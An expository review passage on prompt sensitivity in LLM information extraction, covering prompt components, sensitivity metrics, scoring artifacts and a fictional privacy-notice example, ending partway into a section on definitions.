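# How the wording and context of a prompt affect information extraction by large language models

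## What is information extraction by prompt, and what parts does a prompt have?

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured facts, such as names, dates, relations or filled form fields. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an analyst who tracks airline stocks. Share prices are already in tables, but the fare increases that may affect them are reported in news stories, so someone has to extract the airline, amount and date before a database can use them. For a long time, this required hand-written patterns or a classifier trained on many labelled sentences. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can often extract the facts without either. A person writes a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the model writes out the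 facts.

The drawback is prompt sensitivity: the answer can change with the prompt even when the task stays the same. This can happen when the prompt is reworded, when the source text is added or removed, or when another product's name is put in the question. The measured sensitivity depends on the model and partly on the scoring.

### The tasks

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, illustrate three classic tasks with one sentence: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Named entity recognition finds the names and sorts them by type, so Steve Jobs is a person and Apple an organisation. Relation extraction links the two by identifying that Steve Jobs works for Apple. Event extraction finds the word that marks an event, here "returned", and identifies the participants and their roles, with Jobs as the employee and Apple as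 the employer.

Template filling applies the same idea to a recurring kind of event, using a fixed set of slots. For the airline story, Jurafsky and Martin fill in United as the lead airline, $6 as the amount, 26 October 2006 as the effective date and American as the follower. The story gives the date only as "Thursday", so filling that slot takes some inference as well as copying.

Answering questions from a passage overlaps with these extraction tasks. For example, "Who employs Steve Jobs?" is relation extraction in the form of a question. Xu and colleagues describe QA4RE, a method that rephrases relation extraction as question answering because models had seen few relation-extraction tasks in training and did poorly on them.

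### Extraction as the continuation of a text

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces of roughly four characters in English. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Xu and colleagues write extraction in this form:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

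Here $X$ is the source text, $P$ is the instruction, $Y$ is the answer of $m$ tokens, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer generated before token $i$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

The instruction and the source text enter the formula in the same way, so any word in the prompt can shift the probabilities of the answer, even one the writer considers decoration. The model's earlier output also affects these probabilities, so if the first item is wrong, the later items continue a text that contains the mistake. The formula also doesn't restrict $Y$ to words that occur in $X$. A language model can therefore return a name that is not in the text, unlike an older system that labels each word of the text as inside or outside a name.

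A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness from a comparison between two prompts.

### GPT-3-class models and what replaced them

Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-3-class models, meaning OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and its successors up to GPT-3.5. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. Until then, researchers usually retrained a model for each task on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters unchanged and put the task in the prompt. They call a prompt zero-shot if it has an instruction but no worked examples, one-shot if it has one example, and few-shot if it has as many as fit, typically 10 to 100.

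"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with and without a source text. On CoQA, which is open-book, meaning that the prompt includes a passage to answer from, GPT-3 had F1 scores of 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot (F1 is worked through below). In the same three settings, it got 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions right. That test was closed-book, so GPT-3 had no passage and had to use its parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can state from training alone.

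GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of a web page, not to do what a user wants. Given only a question about an app's privacy policy, it could plausibly continue with a second question, since many web pages are lists of questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model further, using the second model's predictions as a reward. Training a model to follow written requests is called instruction tuning, and the resulting model here was InstructGPT.

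The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. More important for extraction, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT still made up information 21% of the time, about half of GPT-3's 41%. Extraction accounted for only 1.9% of the customer prompts that the team sorted by use, so the tuned models' skill at it probably came mostly from training on other tasks.

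OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 (under the name davinci) and text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 on 4 January 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its running list of retired models. It replaced the three text-davinci models with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it described as trained similarly to text-davinci-003. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for 28 September 2026 and that of gpt-3.5-turbo for 23 October. By mid-November neither appeared among the upcoming shutdowns, and OpenAI was directing users of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to its GPT-6 series. Outside researchers can no longer simply rerun the GPT-3 experiments, so the scores are best read as historical results.

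### The parts of a prompt

A made-up case helps to keep the parts separate. Larkpace is a fictional app with this privacy notice:

> Larkpace is an app for runners. To open an account you give your email address and date of birth, and we store both. During a run we log your location. If you wear a chest strap, we save your heart rate. We do not read your contacts. An outside company handles payments and keeps your card number; we never receive it.

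The question is which personal data the app collects. A full prompt for it could have six parts.

| Part | What it does | In the Larkpace case |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Makes the request | Which personal data does Larkpace collect? |
| Prompt definition | Fixes what to extract and what counts as an instance of it | Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. Count an item only if the app's maker stores it. |
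| Context passage | Supplies the source text | The privacy notice |
| Application name | Identifies the product that the question or the text is about | Larkpace |
| Examples | Show finished cases | Another app's notice, followed by the correct list |
| Output format | Sets the shape of the answer | One item per line, no other text. |

Few prompts have all six parts. A sample prompt in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) consists of an instruction to identify and classify all named entities, a short list of categories, and a request for one entity per line. The prompt defines the categories only by naming them, so it doesn't specify whether a hospital, for example, is a location or an organisation.

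Prompts in working software divide along similar lines. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,500 different prompts from public code on GitHub. Their scheme separates general directions, a question or task, and supporting context. Of the prompts, 97.9% had a question or task and 89.2% had a context. In 94% of the prompts with a context, the context was an input that changed from one run to the next, as one would expect of extraction, which repeats the same job over many documents. Information extraction was among the four most common tasks, whereas it made up only 1.9% of Ouyang and colleagues' sample. That sample came largely from people trying out prompts on a web page, who have less reason than programmers to want structured facts.

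The question itself is a small part of the text. An average prompt in the collection had nearly seven blocks of instruction, and only 18% of all blocks stated or described the central task. The rest covered things such as constraints, format requirements and descriptions of the input. Basmov and colleagues looked only at Python code that used either of two common interfaces, and they used a language model to label the prompts. When they checked 100 prompts by hand, the model had marked out the text of the directions correctly in 69.4% of cases. The percentages for question and context therefore depend on an uncertain division between directions and everything else.

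*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) sorted the parts of prompts into finer categories, using a smaller collection of 2,163 templates (prompts with blanks for the program to fill). Of these templates, 86.7% contained a directive, 56.2% context, 39.7% an output format, 35.7% constraints, 28.4% a role for the model, 27.5% a sequence of steps and 19.9% examples. The share with context is much lower than the 89% found in the larger collection. The difference probably has more to do with how each team defined context than with how programmers write.

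Neither scheme has a category for definitions or for the name of the product. Definitions appear within other parts of the prompt. Among the templates in Mao and colleagues' collection that asked for JSON, a standard format of named fields that other software can read, 44% explained what each field meant and 36% specified no fields. A product name is only a word or two within the question or the passage, so it is easy to overlook that it could affect the result.

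The format request is the part of a prompt whose effect is easiest to see. Mao and colleagues had human raters score 15 outputs per condition for format consistency, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored 3.21 when the prompt simply asked for JSON and 4.86 when it also listed the field names. Even when the prompt described every field, the older Llama 3 model added unrequested explanation around its JSON in 60% of cases. Adding one sentence that forbade other text reduced this to zero. The samples are small, but a gap that large in something as mechanical as format is hard to attribute to chance.

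To find out what a single part does, an experimenter changes it and holds the others still. The Larkpace prompt then comes in four variants:

| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | The notice, then: Which personal data does Larkpace collect? One item per line. |
| Defined | The notice, then: Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. Count an item only if the app's maker stores it. Which personal data does Larkpace collect? One item per line. |
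| No passage | Which personal data does Larkpace collect? One item per line. |
| Renamed | The notice with "Strava" in place of "Larkpace", then: Which personal data does Strava collect? One item per line. |

Each of the last three differs from the plain prompt in one respect. Without the passage, the right response is that the answer is unknown, because Larkpace does not exist and no training data can describe it. In the renamed variant, the notice still supports the same list, but Strava is a real running app, and a model may have parametric knowledge about it that disagrees with the notice.

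### Scoring an answer

By the definition above, the notice contains four correct items: email address, date of birth, location and heart rate. Suppose a model returns five: email address, date of birth, location, contacts and card number. Three of them are right. Precision, the share of extracted items that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall, the share of right items that the model extracted, is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

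$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that listed every noun in a document might reach a recall of 1.0 with a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

Of the two wrong items, "contacts" contradicts the notice, while "card number" is wrong only because the definition excludes data that another company holds. If the scorer's list included "card number", the list would have five items and the output would contain four of them. Precision, recall and F1 would then all be 0.80, and F1 would be 0.13 higher with no change in the model or its answer.

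### Two early tests on GPT-3

MeasEval was a 2021 competition in extracting measurements from scientific papers: the quantity, its unit, and the thing or property measured. Kohler and Daniel (2021), in *What's in a Measurement?*, tested GPT-3 on this task with a few-shot prompt of seven example paragraphs at temperature 0. Prompt and answer together had to fit into 2,049 tokens, which left little room for more examples. GPT-3 reached a precision of 0.402, a recall of 0.157 and an F1 of 0.226, which would have placed 18th of 20 entries. The overall score somewhat understates its performance, since they had dropped several required kinds of annotation to simplify the task, but F1 on quantities alone was still only 0.486. Some of the extracted phrases did not occur in the paragraph at all, and for 26 of the 135 paragraphs the model repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

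They were most troubled that slightly different prompts gave different outputs, even when the only change was swapping the order of two examples. They saw no way to predict which changes would help. They noticed this in informal tests and published no count. Some of their early trials also ran at higher temperatures, so chance may have contributed to the differences, though they cite other researchers who had reported the same thing.

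Results were much better a year later. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, gave hospital notes and medical abstracts to InstructGPT and a related GPT-3 model, neither specially trained for medicine. Zero-shot, the related model expanded clinical abbreviations with an accuracy of 0.86, against 0.79 for always choosing the most common meaning. When listing the medications in a note, InstructGPT had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.83 zero-shot, and 0.90 and 0.92 with one example, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for a conventional extraction tool. InstructGPT also correctly identified the treatment groups of a clinical trial in 17 of 20 abstracts. Instruction tuning is a likely reason for the contrast with MeasEval, but the tasks differ too much to be sure, and listing medications is much simpler than producing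 MeasEval's linked annotations.

The example helped partly by making the model's answers easier to convert into structured data. Agrawal and colleagues did this conversion with a short program they call a resolver. For medications, the resolver took 32 lines of code with a zero-shot prompt and 8 with a one-shot prompt. In a separate test on working out what a pronoun refers to, an example with a wrong answer helped as much as one with the right answer, so the model seems to have learned little from the example except the format.

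Exact rules were harder to convey. The annotation guidelines required "for X weeks", but one output had "X weeks", and real guidelines for clinical annotation often run to several pages. Wording also affected the output. Agrawal and colleagues first used separate prompts for lists of active and discontinued medications, each with the phrase "if any". When a note mentioned two active drugs and no discontinued ones, the second prompt tended to produce the active drugs anyway. They replaced both prompts with a single request for all medications and the status of each, so that the model never had to return an empty list.

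## How is prompt sensitivity measured, and how much of it comes from the scoring?

Measuring prompt sensitivity requires several prompts that ask for the same thing, a set of items (questions or documents) to try them on, and a rule for marking the answers. The marks form a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each prompt. Some measures compare the column averages, while others compare the marks within each row. These measures can disagree about the same model, because its average marks can be similar across prompts even when its marks on individual items vary.

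### Comparing average scores

Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be a model's accuracy or F1 under $n$ prompts, and $\bar{A}$ their mean. The two simplest measures are the gap between the best and worst prompt and the standard deviation over prompts:

$$\text{gap} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j \qquad\qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(A_j - \bar{A})^2}$$

Three prompts with F1 scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 have a gap of 0.20 between the best and worst scores and a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap is easier to picture, but it depends on only two of the prompts, and it can only stay the same or grow as the experimenter tries more.

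Neither number tells a reader whether a comparison between models would survive a change of prompt. For that, researchers rank $K$ models under each prompt and compute Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of prompts:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $k$. The value of $\rho$ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and its average over all pairs of prompts summarizes the whole set. With only four models, swapping the top two lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.8, so small differences in accuracy can change it a lot.

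Sclar and colleagues (2024) built FormatSpread, a method that changes only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites their finding that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. That is a worst case on models from 2023 or earlier, and it is weak evidence of how ordinary rewording affects accuracy.

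Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, looked at ordinary rewordings on a very large scale: 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks they had GPT-3.5 write about 200 versions of the instruction each, and they threw out the faulty ones by hand. To compare many rankings at once they used Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{12}{n^2\,K(K^2-1)}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(T_k - \bar{T}\right)^2$$

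As before, $n$ prompts each rank $K$ models. $T_k$ is the sum of model $k$'s ranks, and $\bar{T}$ is the average of these sums. $W$ is 1 if every prompt produces the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated. Only two of the 25 tasks had a $W$ above 0.85. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one prompt and ninth under another. Changing the single word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so it is hard to give general advice about which word is better.

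The models in the main experiment had at most 15 billion parameters and are now outdated. The set-up probably made the rankings look less stable than they were. Each instruction was tried on only 100 items, so a single item moved a model's score by a full percentage point, and closely matched models could easily swap ranks. On the tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection, Mizrahi and colleagues also counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected string exactly, which they considered strict but fair.

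### Following single items

Suppose a model gets the first two of four items right with prompt A and the other two right with prompt B. Both prompts score 50%, so the gap and the standard deviation between their scores are zero, even though the result for every item changed.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed a measure for this case, the PromptSensiScore (PSS). For each item $i$ it takes every pair of prompts and averages the difference between the two marks $y$, and then it averages over the $N$ items:

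$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k}|y_{ij}-y_{ik}|}{n(n-1)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

If answers are marked right (1) or wrong (0), the PSS is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen item right with one of two randomly chosen prompts and wrong with the other. The four-item example has a PSS of 1.

Zhuo and colleagues regard a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, but a model can meet that threshold and still be very sensitive on some items. With 12 prompts, an item that the model gets right under six and wrong under the other six has an $S_i$ of 36/66, or 0.55. If 18% of the items split this way and the rest never changed, the model's PSS would be just under 0.1. In the same study's tests of eight open models, sensitivity also depended on the task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on common-sense questions but was the most sensitive of the eight on competition mathematics.

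The PSS needs correct answers to compare against, and someone extracting facts from new documents usually has none. The sensitivity measure of Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, uses only the model's own answers. It applies to classification, where the model picks one of $C$ classes. They had language models rewrite the task description until they had 30 versions, and recorded the share $p(c)$ of versions under which the model chose class $c$. Sensitivity is the entropy of those shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

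$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Their second measure, consistency, compares two items that truly belong to the same class. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares for the two items, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|p(c)-q(c)|$$

Suppose the model sorts each kind of data in the Larkpace notice as "collected" or "not collected". It puts card numbers under "not collected" in 24 of 30 versions of the prompt, and contacts in 15 of 30. The sensitivities are 0.72 and 1.0, and the consistency between the two is 0.7. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording causes similar mistakes across a whole class, and a better prompt may fix them together. When consistency is low, the mistakes vary from item to item.

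Errica and colleagues used the measure to find a weakness in a prompt for sorting questions by answer type. Llama 3 was most sensitive on questions about dates. After they added a sentence stating that dates belong to the class "Number", the sensitivity of one such question fell from 0.67 to 0.08, and correct answers rose from 17 to 29 out of 30. A model that makes the same mistake under every wording has a sensitivity of 0, so low sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Errica and colleagues also treated invalid output as an extra class, so a formatting failure counts as a change of answer.

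### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers had mistaken faults in scoring for faults in models. They tested seven models, four of them small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional, rigid method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability on multiple-choice questions, and used a program to look for the answer in a set form on open questions. In the other method, a language model read the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

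On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which fell to 0.005 with the judge. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge from another company gave nearly the same results. On the mathematics benchmark, where the conventional program could detect when two expressions were equal, the rankings were stable under both methods, so a carefully written scoring rule can give rankings as stable as a judge's.

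This is strong evidence that many of the older gaps were inflated. It is weaker as evidence that the models themselves are stable. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation among the same four models reached only 0.50 even with the judge. And Hua and colleagues ran a human check that points the other way from their conclusion. People marked the answers of one model to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates:

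| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

They take these figures as confirmation that templates have minimal impact. But on 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, and rigid scoring can't be the cause because people marked the answers. The share was 34% on NarrativeQA, which is the closest to extraction because it asks questions about a long text. I think 27% is still a lot, even though fifty questions per benchmark is a small sample and agreement under all 12 templates is a demanding standard, since a single odd template can break it.

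The ARC-Challenge figures for Gemma-2 look contradictory: a standard deviation of half a point, and 14% of questions that changed. Simple arithmetic reconciles them. Take 1,000 questions, and suppose that 140 are coin tosses, which the model gets right half the time, independently under each prompt. The other 860 never change. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.006$$

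Under any given prompt, the model's lucky and unlucky guesses roughly cancel out. Its average score therefore barely changes from prompt to prompt, even though it gets different questions wrong each time.

Sadrieh measured this cancellation directly. The local span of an item is the difference between its best and worst mark across templates, averaged over all items. The global span is the difference between the average scores of the best and the worst template. The interaction fraction compares the two:

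$$\text{interaction fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

The fraction is 0 if the same template is best for every item and the same one worst. In the four-item example above, it is 1. Across 11 datasets and four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh had fine-tuned in several ways, it averaged 54%, so comparing only the best and worst templates hides more than half of the item-level range. The fraction was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates consistently did badly, and over 70% on two other tests. It was lower in the larger models, with 66% for the smaller Qwen model and 41% for the larger one.

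Sadrieh describes the 54% as a share of per-example variability, but it is a ratio of ranges, not a share of variance. The scoring is also open to the objection that Hua and colleagues raised. The main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer, so a correct answer in other words loses marks. Sadrieh chose it because ranking answer options by probability can hide changes in what the model writes. On ARC-Challenge, however, scoring by option probability made Gemma-2 look far more erratic than its written answers did. This method can either hide or exaggerate sensitivity, which makes it poor evidence for either side of the argument, so the human marks are the most useful evidence here.

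Larger and more recent models have less of the problem, but they still have it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions with typos, stray punctuation, added personas and paraphrases, and split the variance of the right-or-wrong marks $Y$ into two parts. With $p_i$ as the share of prompts under which the model gets item $i$ right, the split is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{prompts}}$$

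With right-or-wrong marks, the prompt part is the PSS rescaled by a factor of $(n-1)/2n$. The prompt part made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from chance. Paraphrasing was much less harmful than typos and spacing errors. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the worst word-level change. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.7 and 9.3 points.

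On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance to prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts the figure for the same test at 2.7%, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Messing's percentage refers to the uncertainty of the overall score, where changes on single questions cancel out, while Romanou and colleagues analysed the marks on individual questions. Messing's wordings also kept the answer format fixed and contained no deliberate errors.

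Hua and colleagues are therefore largely right about averages, and people choosing between two models can trust a well-scored benchmark more than the 2024 results suggested. This is much less reassuring for someone extracting facts from a particular contract or medical note, because a model's average score can stay steady even if it makes different errors with each wording.

### Scoring extracted facts

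Scoring can mark a good answer wrong in more ways in extraction than in multiple choice. Named entities are usually scored by exact match between the extracted span of text and the annotated one. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) points out that even the smallest boundary error then counts twice, as a false positive and a false negative.

In the Larkpace case, suppose one prompt produces the four correct items and another produces "heart rate from a chest strap" in place of "heart rate". Under exact matching, the second answer has three hits, one wrong item and one missing item, so its F1 is 0.75. If the model had left heart rate out, precision would have been 1.0 and F1 0.86, so exact matching penalizes the near miss more than the omission. If any overlap counts as a match, F1 is 1.0 for both prompts and the scores no longer differ between prompts.

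Differences of this size occur in practice. *NERdME* (2026), which uses a dataset of entities in software project documentation, reports that the best zero-shot F1 for conference names was 77.4% when any overlap counted and 47.6% under exact matching. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), which looks at product descriptions, gives the example of a model that returns "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" where the answer key has "Fiji". Language models tend to write fuller answers than the short labels in benchmarks, and a prompt that encourages detail will score lower under exact matching even if it finds the same facts.

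Lenient matching can also cause scoring errors. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) uses a relaxed rule that accepts an item with the right label if either string contains the other. Under that rule, "date" would match "date of birth". Allowing a limited number of character differences suits models that make small corrections to the text they extract. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025) reports that, in tests on historical documents, the model tended to correct spelling and change hyphenation, so its extractions no longer matched the text word for word. A search that allowed one error in every five characters located all of them.

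The share of errors that come only from how the answer is worded depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) compares strict, medium and lenient matching and finds that leniency raises scores most in open-ended extraction, where many errors were near misses. In tasks that require several linked fields, such as MeasEval, wording was not the main cause of failure. Scoring faults therefore explain unstable results better for lists of names than for relations or events.

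Output that software can't read is a separate problem. In one example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), the prompt asked for JSON with the fields "answer" and "explanation". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, the model still gave the right diagnosis but named its field "My answer is", so a program looking for "answer" would find nothing. The Japanese clinical study repairs truncated JSON where it can, and scores a response with no recoverable list as an empty list.

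That convention can by itself create a gap in scores between prompts. Suppose a model has a precision and recall of 0.90, but under one prompt 10% of its otherwise typical responses are unreadable. Recall falls to 0.81 and F1 to 0.85, although the model has understood the documents just as well. An organisation that needs working software should count those failures, while a researcher asking whether wording affects comprehension should report them separately.

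A judge model can accept harmless differences in wording, but its verdicts may also depend on how its own prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a test of two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. The judges in both cases had no answer key. Those in Hua and colleagues' study were given the correct answer and agreed closely, and extraction with an annotated answer key is more like their task.

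Finally, answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine accuracy points, even at temperature 0. Average scores are often steadier. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 1.2% of variance to repeat runs in a comparison of reasoning methods, and 0.6% in a comparison of models. However, about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that share would include changes in single answers between runs.

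Distinguishing sensitivity to wording from variation between runs requires both rewording the prompt and repeating it unchanged. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated ratings. Five runs of one prompt on one model agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is full agreement, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when changes of prompt and model counted as error. Averaging five runs raised reliability to 0.78, whereas averaging four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Because the ratings are simulated, these numbers illustrate the arithmetic and not the behaviour of any real model. For extraction, a practical check is to compute the PSS twice, once across rewordings and once across repeats of a single prompt. Only the excess of the first over the second is evidence of sensitivity to wording.

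### Separating the definition, the passage and the name

Rewording a prompt leaves the request the same, but adding a prompt definition, a context passage or an application name changes the information the model receives, so each addition needs to be a separate factor. Kishore makes the same distinction for rating instructions, treating a version that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a paraphrase.

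Rewording a question can easily change its meaning by accident. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had language models write nine rewordings for each of 11,469 trivia questions. One question asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the reworded version asked at which "geographical location". Llama 3.1 answered the new version with "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum, which counted as a failure. That failure is partly due to the rewording, which no longer asks for a city.

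The standard way to separate three factors is a 2×2×2 design. Each factor is either present or absent, which gives eight conditions, and every item appears in all eight. For the question about personal data, the items would be real apps with published privacy notices. In the conditions that omit the app's name, the experimenter replaces it with "the app" in both the question and the notice. All eight conditions must use the same answer key. Otherwise, adding the definition would change the key as well as the prompt, as in the dispute over Larkpace's card numbers.

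Testing one change at a time is cheaper, but it can mislead. Consider these invented accuracies for the four conditions without a definition:

| | No passage | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| **No name** | 5% | 80% |
| **Name** | 55% | 78% |

With neither a name nor a passage, the model can only guess. The name alone lets it draw on parametric knowledge about a familiar app, and accuracy rises by 50 points. When the passage is already there, adding the name lowers accuracy by 2 points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

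$$(78 - 80) - (55 - 5) = -52 \text{ points}$$

An experimenter's conclusion about the name would depend on the starting prompt. Removing the name from the full prompt makes little difference, but adding it to the bare question makes a very large one. The average effect of +24 points does not describe either case.

A model at 80% has no room to gain 50 points, so the ceiling on accuracy explains part of the interaction, but not all of it. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the effect of the name is +3.15 without the passage and −0.12 with it, so the interaction is still large and negative.

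For all eight conditions, let $D$, $P$ and $N$ be 1 when the definition, passage or name is present and 0 when it is absent. A model of the expected score is then

$$\begin{aligned} E(y) = {} & \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_P P + \beta_N N \\ & + \beta_{DP}DP + \beta_{DN}DN + \beta_{PN}PN + \beta_{DPN}DPN \end{aligned}$$

In the example, $\beta_0$ is 5, $\beta_N$ is 50, $\beta_P$ is 75 and $\beta_{PN}$ is −52, which add up to the 78% for both. The last coefficient, $\beta_{DPN}$, measures how much a definition changes the interaction between passage and name. If the interaction were −40 points with a definition, $\beta_{DPN}$ would be +12.

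To keep wording and chance out of these estimates, each condition needs several equivalent wordings and a few repeat runs. The analysis includes terms for the item and the wording, much as Messing does for benchmark scores. With 200 apps, five wordings and three runs, the eight conditions take 24,000 calls. The number of apps limits the precision more than the number of calls does. If each condition had its own sample of 200 apps and one answer per app, the standard error would be about 6 points for the interaction and about 4 for the 2-point drop. Chance could then easily explain the drop, but not the interaction of −52. Using the same apps in every condition usually reduces both errors, because an app with a confusing notice then affects both sides of a comparison.

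## Does a clearer definition of what to extract improve the answers?

A clearer definition can improve the answers, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave GPT-5 the guidelines that human annotators had used on medical abstracts. Its F1 score rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on one dataset, but only from 0.74 to 0.76 on another.

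One explanation is that a definition helps when the wanted category differs from the ordinary meaning of the term and the model can apply the definition. Otherwise it may have no effect or make the answers worse. Many of the experiments below fit this explanation, but some don't, and few changed only the definition.

### Three kinds of clarity

A prompt can be clear about the task, the category, or borderline cases. In the Larkpace prompt, the question states the task. The first sentence of the prompt definition defines the category, personal data. The second limits it to what the app's maker stores, which settles the borderline case of the card number. Even the full prompt leaves some cases unclear, such as heart rate that the app saves only for runners who wear a chest strap.

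A prompt is underspecified if two careful readers could follow it and still give different answers. Given such a prompt, a model tends to follow the reading its training made most probable. Kim and colleagues think this is why bare prompts do poorly on specialized benchmarks. In their view, the models have the medical knowledge but don't interpret the labels according to the annotators' conventions.

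Some simple arithmetic shows what the explanation predicts. Suppose that without a definition a model always follows ordinary usage, and that the wanted category differs from ordinary usage on a share $d$ of the items. With the definition, the model gets a fraction $a$ of those items right. The longer prompt also causes mistakes on a fraction $h$ of the other items. The change in accuracy is then

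$$\Delta = d\,a - (1-d)\,h$$

With invented values of 0.8 for $a$ and 0.02 for $h$, the definition adds about 23 points if $d$ is 0.30 and takes away 0.4 points if $d$ is 0.02. A weaker model, with an $a$ of 0.2 and an $h$ of 0.15, would lose 4.5 points even when $d$ is 0.30.

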